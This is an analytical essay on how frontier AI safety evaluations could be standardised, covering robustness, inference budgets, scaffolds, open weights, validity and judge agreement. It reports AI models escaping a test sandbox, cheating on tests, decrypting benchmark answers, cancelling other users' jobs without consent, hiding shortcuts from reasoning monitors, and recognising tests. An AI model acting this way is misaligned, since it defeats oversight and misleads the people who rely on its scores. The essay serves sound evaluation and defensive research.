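All three call for results that are valid and that other people can check. According to the network's guidance, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the score holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same score). The Code and the Forum also agree that developers should use several kinds of test and allow for imperfect elicitation.

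The Code lets developers set the most important numbers. According to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and apply them with a suitable safety margin. Two developers could follow these rules and still reach opposite verdicts on equally capable models because one chose a lower threshold or a wider margin. The Forum's report gives several ways to choose a threshold but doesn't recommend a single one for every case.

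NIST's draft is narrower and therefore more useful as a model for a technical standard. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and plans guidance on other kinds of test. In July 2026 the network built on the draft with more detailed advice on elicitation, but it didn't cover safeguard tests, trials with people or how to interpret results. The most detailed guidance is therefore for automated benchmarks, which are the cheapest tests and the least direct measure of real harm.

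That may be changing. On 24 November, NIST published a first draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses for advanced AI). However, another NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a method that helps organisations build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. This could make a test fit its purpose better, but it would make results harder to compare.

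### Why a protocol must cover containment

A test that brings out a model's most dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. A protocol therefore has to specify what the model can reach during the test and how the testers will stop it.

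The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded in October with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They recommend giving agents only the access the task requires and, where possible, running them on machines that the tester discards afterwards. Any network traffic should go through a monitored gateway to a short list of permitted addresses. Testers also need a way to shut the agents down quickly and, after an incident, should verify the containment before restarting. The agencies tell testers to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

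A standard could make most of these controls compulsory, including a shutdown drill before the first run. Deciding whether they are strong enough for a particular model is harder, because the tester doesn't yet know how capable that model is. The safest assumption is that it is somewhat more capable than the last one.

Containment also affects what a score means. If an agent escapes and finds the answers, its score no longer measures the skill being tested. If the tester cuts off the internet, the score may be too low, since a real attacker would have internet access. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a released system should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. By that rule, if a model without internet access fails to break into a network, the test shows only that it can't do so offline. To support a broader claim, the tester would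 have to give the model more realistic access, which would require better containment.

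## Why the same test gives different results on different kinds of system

Internet access is only one of many conditions that can change a score. Two developers can run the same questions under the same written rules and still get results that regulators can't compare, because their systems may differ in the neural network, the computing power allowed for answering, or the software around the model. Car regulators mostly avoid this problem because a crash-test dummy's head registers acceleration the same way in a petrol car and an electric one, but some AI measures work only on the kind of network they were designed for.

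### Robustness measures made for image classifiers

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a network behaves as required. Its introductory example is a classifier that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label such as "car" or "airplane". A tester can ask whether changing one pixel would change the label, and for a given network and image the answer is yes or no. A more practical requirement is that a picture of a car should keep its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees.

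ISO/IEC calls this property stability. To check it, a tester has to define the permitted inputs and the possible outputs, and know what the output should be. That is easy enough for pictures of cars but much harder for a chatbot.

The first difficulty lies in the inputs. ISO/IEC notes that there are infinitely many valid English sentences and suggests bounding them by length. But even with a limit of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible texts. A small change to a text can also change the right answer, as when adding "not" to a question reverses its meaning, whereas altering one pixel in an image of a car doesn't change what the image shows.

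It is also hard to judge stability from a language model's outputs. If a user misspells "carpet" in a question about wine stains, the model may suggest salt instead of soda water, and both answers may be fine. Many models also pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A stable model can also be unsafe, for example if it explains how to make a poison however the user words the request.

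A robustness measure for text needs a definition of a bad answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says a tester has to specify the inputs, the outputs, the attacks that count, and the attacker's goals and their consequences, which together determine the undesirable outputs. Testers who make different choices will measure different things under the name of robustness. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against machine-learning systems, argues that such problems are less clearly defined for language models than for older systems, and harder to solve and evaluate. Even the simple problem of withstanding small changes to an input remains largely unsolved.

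Statistical methods carry over somewhat better because they test a sample of inputs instead of trying to prove something about all of them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of Part 3, suggests swapping neighbouring letters in a text or adding a random web address to it, then checking whether the output changes. This works well if the output is a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It also works for multiple-choice questions, which COMPL-AI used to measure robustness.

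The draft is least helpful for agents. It describes a property called reachability, meaning whether a system acting step by step can end up in a forbidden state. A regulator would want to know this about an agent with access to a company's computers. But the draft says testers should use statistical methods to check reachability only when the space of possible outputs is small enough, because they could otherwise miss the sequences that lead to failure. An agent that can type any command has an enormous number of possible outputs.

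### What different networks let a tester see

The results of formal methods also depend on the network's architecture, or internal design. ISO/IEC's Part 2 describes techniques for four architectures, including transformers, which most language models use, and says that attention layers are the hardest part of a transformer to verify. A formal method can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, so two networks that behave equally well could get different results because one is easier to analyse.

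Measures of a model's internals have a similar problem, because activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as it runs, differ from one model to the next. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input and might be used, for example, to detect signs that the model is lying.

| Kind of model | How it works | What a tester has to allow for |
|---|---|---|
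| Dense | Uses all its parameters for every token | Every layer produces a full set of activations for each token |
| Mixture-of-experts | A router sends each token to a few groups of parameters, called experts | An expert has no activations for tokens that went elsewhere |
| Diffusion | Starts with noise or blanks and refines the whole answer over several steps | Activations change at every step, and log-perplexity is usually only an upper bound |
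| Multimodal | Takes images or sound as well as text | An attacker can hide a request in a picture, which a text-only test would miss |

These kinds overlap, since a multimodal model can also be a mixture-of-experts model. A probe that reads the signal shared by all the experts can still work on a mixture-of-experts model, but one built for particular neurons in a dense model has nothing equivalent to read there. Each model needs its own probe, and a score of 0.8 from one probe doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. A single limit for all probes would therefore apply to a different measurement in every model.

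Limited access is another obstacle. The draft of Part 3 includes a measure of a network's uncertainty, which the tester calculates from the probabilities the network assigns to its possible outputs. Outside testers can't calculate this measure if the developer returns only the finished text.

Some tests search for dangerous plans in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Other models write none, and some developers show users only a summary or nothing at all. Even the full text may be a poor guide if training has taught the model to leave things out. Such a test will find no dangerous plans in a model that writes no reasoning, but that is not evidence that the model is safe.

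### Two systems that change places

If an AI system has a 10% chance of breaking into a test computer on each try, its chance of at least one success is about 65% in ten independent tries and above 95% in 29. The number of tries is part of the inference budget, along with the tokens, time or money a system may use, so a score means little unless the tester also reports the budget.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success. An average score of 10% could also come from a system that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, and extra tries wouldn't help that system. Extra tries can therefore reverse the ranking of two systems. For example, on a test of 100 hacking tasks, System A might always solve the same 30 tasks and never solve the rest, while System B has a 10% chance of solving each task on every try.

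| Tries per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 27% |
| 4 | 30% | 34% |
| 10 | 30% | 65% |

A looks more dangerous than B with up to three tries, but less dangerous with four or more. If a rule required stronger safeguards at 50%, neither system would need them after one try, but B would after seven.

Giving both systems the same number of tries isn't obviously fair either. If a try costs $4 with A and $1 with B, an attacker with $4 per task gets one try from A or four from B, and B is already ahead. The last row is the most relevant for a hacker, who can make many attempts and see which one worked.

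The ranking of models on a test can reverse when they are allowed more tokens per question. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four small or medium-sized open models with limits of between 64 and 4,096 tokens. On school mathematics with 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B got 62.4% right and GPT-OSS 20B got 48.6%. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest score of the four, at 92.3%.

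Part of the difference in results comes from token limits that cut models off before they finish. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B, which reasons at length, failed to finish 59.7% of a set of hard science questions, while LLaMA-3.3 70B failed to finish 0.5%. A low limit therefore penalises models that write out their reasoning. But raising the limit doesn't always help. Guedes de Souza and Panisson allowed for unfinished answers and still found that, on 3% to 19% of questions, models were right at one limit and wrong at a higher one.

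### How much a larger budget adds

The most thorough measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They gave the models far more tokens than usual, summarised earlier work when a model's memory filled up, and let models submit up to 999 answers. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they compared the results with those at the largest budget testers typically use.

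| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
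| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because typical budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The HealthBench score barely moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold, probably because a model giving medical advice can't check its answer the way a programmer can check code by running a test.

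Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they weren't. Even the lower figure is a generous estimate, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer was correct, while a real user without an answer key would have to choose one.

The cybersecurity results are the most worrying for regulators. All ten models tested on AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. In separate tests on simulated networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This required no special skill from the operator, so an attacker who can't write a better scaffold can still improve results by buying more tokens.

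A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. AISI therefore also measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A rule for models with a horizon above 8 hours would apply to these models at the larger budget but not at the smaller one.

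Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test that keeps the same small token limit every year can make progress look slower than it is. AISI found that the recent trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Some systems gain almost nothing from a larger token budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a substantial increase barely changed one model's success rate on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, even though the model had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that bigger budgets raised scores on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive security work. A regulator therefore has to measure the effect of budget for each model and subject, rather than apply one correction to all of them.

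### Scaffolds and filters

A scaffold can change a score as much as a budget can. AISI found that better tools consistently improved models' results in its cybersecurity tests, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK. An agent test therefore measures a particular combination of model and scaffold. If one developer spent a month on its model's scaffold and a rival used a free one, the difference between their scores partly reflects the engineers' work on the scaffolds.

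The test environment is part of the combination too. El Filali and Bedar point out that a task may leave out the name of a file that the grading software expects. A capable agent will then fail unless it guesses the name. Some tests also use another AI to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment in which the choice of simulated customer changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

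Even when testers record the whole combination, they may have too few tasks to compare two combinations. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, examined 34 runs of software agents on the same 48 tasks. The best run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, but this gap of 14.6 percentage points was too small to show statistically that the more expensive agent was better. Across seven benchmarks, they also listed the best-value agents in order, each costing more and scoring higher than the one before, and compared neighbouring agents. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the difference in accuracy could have been due to chance.

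Test results also depend on whether the model is tested with a filter. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate filter stops 90% of the rest. Only 1% get through if the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, but more get through if the filter tends to miss the same cleverly worded requests as the model. For a business customer who uses the model without the filter, 10% get through. A tester should therefore report results with and without the filter, and specify which version the public can use.

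### Teams of agents

Many companies now run several AI agents together, and a team can behave differently from its members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The study tested which goal they would sacrifice, since they could not meet both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each would already bring the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,080.

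A single AI agent and a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers, each wrote a program to detect sepsis. All nine team members ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

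Stronger models don't always make worse teams. On a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The others lost between 12 and 17. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on a different task, therefore doesn't show how a team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. The teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the evidence was weaker for the news recommender.

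The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification first. Having the agents review one another's work or giving them a group chat didn't reliably help. The experiments used only Claude models and goals designed to conflict, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The agents in that study had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines agents that serve different people. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. One Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

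Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often had the opposite fault and cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did so.

In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. After the researchers told every agent to book the patient before ending the call, to act on information from relatives and not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, the separate agents reached 95.3%. These figures measure performance, so they aren't direct evidence of danger, but they do show how much results depend on instructions.

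A protocol for testing teams of agents therefore has to specify the number of agents, their roles, how they communicate and who is responsible for safety. A developer can't test every arrangement its customers might choose, but it could at least test a few common ones and tell customers which ones it tested.

### Models that anyone can change

If a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can download the model, remove its filters and train it further. According to techUK's summary, malicious actors can tamper with such models' safeguards more easily. A test of the released version therefore shows how the model responds to ordinary users but not what a determined attacker could get from it.

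Suppose an open-weight model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and a closed model that people can reach only through its developer's service refuses 95%. If $200 of extra training cuts the open model's refusal rate to 3%, its higher original score offers little protection against anyone with $200 and some skill.

Testers should therefore try the modification themselves. They can remove the model's refusals, measure its dangerous capabilities, and record how much money, data and expertise the removal took. To make results comparable, a standard would have to specify the attacker's resources, for instance one engineer, one week and $10,000 of computing. Without such a limit, testers would have no clear point at which to stop, since someone with enough resources could train almost any ability into a model.

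Open models also need a wider margin in the budget for answering. The provider of a closed model can limit how many tokens a customer uses or cut off a suspicious account. The developer of an open model can't do either when the model runs on someone else's computers, and can't recall it if a better scaffold appears a year later. Users often compress open models to run them on cheaper hardware, and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 recommends checking whether such changes in numerical precision affect robustness.

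It is reasonable to test modified versions of an open model before release, because people are certain to modify it once it is published. Developers may object that this holds them responsible for what strangers do. The objection is partly fair, since a closed model can also leak or be stolen, but that is only a possibility. One drawback is that the tester has to create the dangerous version and then contain it carefully.

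### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest way to handle differences in architecture is to judge only outward behaviour. A regulator could measure how often a system helps with an attack, regardless of whether it uses a mixture of experts, diffusion or written reasoning. Crash tests work this way, and it is probably the best basis for comparing systems from different developers. However, finding rare failures takes many trials, and behaviour alone can't show whether a model behaved well for the right reasons. A model that recognises the test may behave well only during the test, and looking inside the model might be the only way to find out. The tester also still has to choose a budget and a scaffold.

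The budget problem has a fairly good solution, which is to report a curve instead of a single score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this, and their method doesn't need a separate test for every budget. They ran each task up to a high limit and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, which gives the results for all the smaller budgets as well. They also calculated how fast the score was still rising at the limit:

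$$g=\frac{y(\text{limit})-y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

where $y$ is the score in percent. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, $g$ is about 10, so a tenfold increase would add roughly 10 points if the trend continued. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 as weak growth. A regulator could tell testers to keep raising the budget until they reach that level, which is close to AISI's plan to define "minimum informative budgets".

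Plotting scores against budget can be expensive. Testing one model on 100 tasks, with five runs each and a limit of 30 million tokens per run, could take up to 15 billion tokens. At $2 per million, that is $30,000 for one benchmark, and on SWE-Bench Pro the extra tokens added only 0.3 points. Curves that measure budget in money also need common accounting rules. Srinivasan and Menzies found one published cost that was 11.7 times their own estimate because the two calculations treated stored prompts differently. Someone must also decide which budget counts before a curve can be used to judge a system.

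A regulator could control for differences between scaffolds by requiring every developer to use the same one. AISI does something like this in its time-horizon tests, which use a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but it makes them easier to compare. A common scaffold understates some models more than others, because it favours those whose training happened to suit it, and it also goes out of date. It is therefore useful for following trends, but a decision about whether a model is dangerous should also take account of the best scaffold available to the tester.

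The most flexible option is to let each developer choose its own measures, as long as they support the same claim. For example, every developer might have to show that its system doesn't make a novice significantly more likely to produce a dangerous virus than a search engine would. A dense model's developer could use probes as part of its evidence, while a diffusion model's developer could rely on trials with people. This approach resembles a safety case and suits new designs that no existing test fits.

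Letting developers choose their own measures also makes the assessor's job much harder. Developers will tend to choose measures that make their systems look good, and an assessor would need to understand every method well enough to notice. Two developers could both prove the claim, and no one could tell which system was safer. ISO/IEC allows comparisons between networks only if they perform the same task, over the same range of inputs and with the same objective. A regulator could similarly specify the attacker, the inference budget and the permitted modifications in the claim. Developers could still choose their evidence, but it would have to cover those conditions.

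## Whether a test measures the risk it is meant to measure

A regulator could specify the attacker, the budget and the permitted modifications and still test the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Many AI risks are also hard to observe directly. For example, nobody can wait for a biological attack to find out whether a test of biological risk was accurate.

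### From a biology quiz to a weapon

Suppose a model scores 80% on a multiple-choice virology test on which experts average 60%. Whether this score shows that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon depends on several kinds of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, distinguishes these kinds.

| Kind of validity | What would have to be true of the virology test |
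|---|---|
| Face | The questions look relevant to making a weapon |
| Content | They cover every important ability, including practical laboratory work |
| Ecological | Answering them resembles what the model would do for a real user |
| Predictive | Models with higher scores go on to help novices more |
| Convergent | The scores agree with other tests of the same ability |
| Discriminant | The scores don't simply follow some other ability, such as general knowledge |

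Face validity is easy to achieve and proves little. Content validity is harder for a multiple-choice test, which can't show whether someone could keep cells alive in a laboratory. Ecological validity is also harder, because a real user wouldn't give the model four possible answers, one of them correct. Discriminant validity is a problem because newer models do better at nearly everything, so a rising biology score may only reflect general progress. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) assesses the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 benchmarks.

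Predictive validity matters most to a regulator, but there is little evidence that the tests have it. In the trial with 153 novices, models that had beaten experts on biology benchmarks gave people no significant advantage in the laboratory. One trial can't show whether models with higher scores help novices more. Researchers would have to repeat it with models that score, for example, 40%, 60% and 80%, and check whether novices succeed more often with the higher-scoring models.

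Even then, the model would have to add something to what a novice could find with a search engine, and the novice would have to manage the rest of the attack, such as obtaining materials. A high score is therefore weak evidence of danger, but a low score is somewhat better evidence of safety, because a model that gets basic virology wrong is unlikely to guide a novice well, unless it gave wrong answers on purpose.

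A knowledge test also doesn't show whether the released model would help with a dangerous request. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. An early variant without the separate biological filters rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, as the variants with full safeguards had throughout. All of the variants would probably have scored similarly on a virology knowledge test.

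Some newer tests are closer to real scientific work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results for it from seven academics, so the answers are unlikely to be in the training data. However, 21 results is a small sample, and predicting results is only one part of laboratory work. In another test, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. This resembles real laboratory work more closely than a quiz does, but a simulation leaves out the manual skill that novices lack.

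### What 445 benchmarks have in common

Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmarks in general support the claims researchers base on them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then checked these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

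About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often tried to measure qualities such as "harmlessness" that researchers define differently. Fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

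About 12% of the benchmarks took their questions solely from datasets that were easy to obtain, which can distort a test in ways that are hard to see. For example, students take the American mathematics exam AIME without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on AIME and still struggle with larger numbers. A weapons test built from university biology exams might have a similar flaw, because lecturers choose questions to suit a course and have no reason to ask about the steps where attackers get stuck.

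Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers precisely define the property they want to measure, say what they leave out, measure its parts separately and choose questions that represent the whole subject. The researchers also recommend checking that unrelated demands, such as a strict answer format, don't affect the score. A regulator could turn this advice into a useful checklist, but a benchmark could meet every item and still fail to predict harm.

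The review is limited to published academic benchmarks, and AI companies keep many of their safety tests private. Expert reviewers also often disagreed about what a benchmark had done, even with a shared set of questions. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Risks that public benchmarks leave out

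Even if each benchmark is valid for its own subject, the whole collection could miss the most important risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the EU AI Act's taxonomy of model capabilities. Caban reports that 61.6% of the coverage relevant to regulation concerned hallucination, the tendency to present false statements as fact. Another 31.2% concerned reliable performance, which left about 7% for everything else. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage, although they are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

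Counting questions is a crude measure of coverage, since one long task for an agent can reveal more about a model than a thousand quiz questions can. Developers also have private tests for some of the abilities the benchmarks miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, has a section on AI self-improvement, and OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for that ability. But if a regulator accepted the benchmarks in the study as the "standardised protocols and tools" of Article 55, a developer could comply without testing any of these three abilities.

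### When judges disagree

A test with good questions still needs someone to score the answers. Suppose two judges each flag 50 of 1,000 answers as harmful and give the same verdict on 920. An agreement rate of 92% sounds good, but most answers are harmless, so even two judges who flagged 5% of the answers at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.92-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx0.16$$

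Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The low value makes sense because the two judges flagged only ten answers in common.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two fixed judges who sort answers into categories. Fleiss' kappa is for three or more judges. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing ratings and scales such as 1 to 5, where a one-point disagreement should count for less than a four-point one.

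Many researchers report none of these. In an August 2026 paper, Caban surveyed 55 papers related to agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He judged that about 80% of the 55 had missing, unsuitable or incomplete statistics. Three language models repeated his classification and gave estimates from 61% to 84%, so the count of 26 is more reliable. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, which probably makes the field look worse than it is.

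Caban cites an experiment that compared automated judges with people. Software that searched the answers for expected words agreed with human judges barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.05. A single language model reached 0.57 but a panel of three reached only 0.43, so adding judges doesn't always help. Two people reached 0.84 with each other.

A scoring method can also give consistent results that are wrong. As Caban points out, a program that checks for the word "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Using human experts as scorers doesn't always solve the problem. In one study he cites, three psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health and agreed less than chance would predict, with an alpha of −0.20.

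Caban proposes eight rules for people who evaluate agents:

1. Check simulated users against real ones, and report how closely the results agree.
2. Choose the agreement statistic to fit the number of judges and the type of scale.
3. Report both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for graded scales.
4. Use AI judges from at least two companies, because models tend to favour their own family.
5. Require an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for decisions about release or compliance.
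6. Have experts check whether automatically generated tasks test the intended ability.
7. Check the results separately for different groups of users, including speakers of different dialects.
8. Make the agreement statistic, its threshold and the reason for choosing it a required part of every report.

The last rule would be the easiest to put into a standard. The figures of 0.70 and 0.80 are Caban's proposals, and a regulator might reasonably choose others. He also argues that if judges can't reach the threshold, testers should define the property more clearly instead of lowering the threshold. This is good advice for anyone who wants to set a pass mark for "harmful" answers, because a model's score means little if it depends on which judge read its answers.

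### How a score wears out

A valid test can stop being valid once developers have a reason to score well on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A legal pass mark would give developers an especially strong reason to score well.

Test answers sometimes leak. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, but its answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and the software site GitHub, where a model can come across them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A high score obtained in either way does not show skill at finding obscure facts.

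Other tests have faults in the scoring. SWE-bench Verified gives models programming problems from real software projects and grades their solutions with automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. As Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two effects don't cancel out, because each affects some models more than others. Caban cites a study in which additional tests changed 41% of the benchmark's leaderboard. The same study found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in another benchmark.

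Models can also exploit a faulty test during the evaluation. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as any attempt to improve the result by exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy. It warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

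Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as success and 40% if it counts as failure. If the tester leaves out the 20 tasks, the score is 50%. In a test of dangerous capabilities, counting cheating as failure could make the model look too weak, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. A protocol should therefore set the scoring rule in advance and require testers to report all three figures.

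Selective reporting can inflate a score even without a leak or a bug. A developer that runs a test five times and publishes the best result will usually report a higher score than one that runs it once, even if their models are equally good. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wondered whether re-running tests under different conditions had helped OpenAI improve GPT-6 Astra's published scores. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said the system card gave "barely any details" about an internal hallucination benchmark and left out even the number of questions. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or chance.

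### A penalty on written reasoning

Training on a safety measure can make the measure less reliable without making the model much safer. For example, a developer might measure how often a model's written reasoning shows signs of misbehaviour. Suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for reasoning that discusses a shortcut, and the model now takes 80 shortcuts but mentions only 40 of them.

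The penalty makes a model write about shortcuts less often, either because it takes fewer of them or because it leaves more of them out of its reasoning. In this example, a monitor that relied on the reasoning would miss one shortcut in ten before the penalty and half of them afterwards. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would report a fall of more than half, although the model took only a fifth fewer shortcuts.

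Safety researchers generally advise developers not to penalise what models write in their reasoning, because doing so can teach models to leave out misbehaviour. Regulators could cause the same problem if they set a maximum rate for misbehaviour that appears in the reasoning, since the easiest way to comply might be to train the model not to mention it. A regulator that wants to use written reasoning as evidence should therefore ask whether the developer has trained on it.

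### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness may be the most serious threat to the validity of safety tests, because it can affect many of them at once. Testers detect it in three main ways, each of which misses different cases.

Evaluators can search the model's output and reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that evaluators found such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, especially when the scenarios were strange. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of the tests or might only show its awareness less.

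A developer can also look for evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity. At Anthropic, an investigator examines each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Awareness would be much less of a problem if the model behaved the same whether or not it thought it was being tested, which Anthropic encourages Claude to do.

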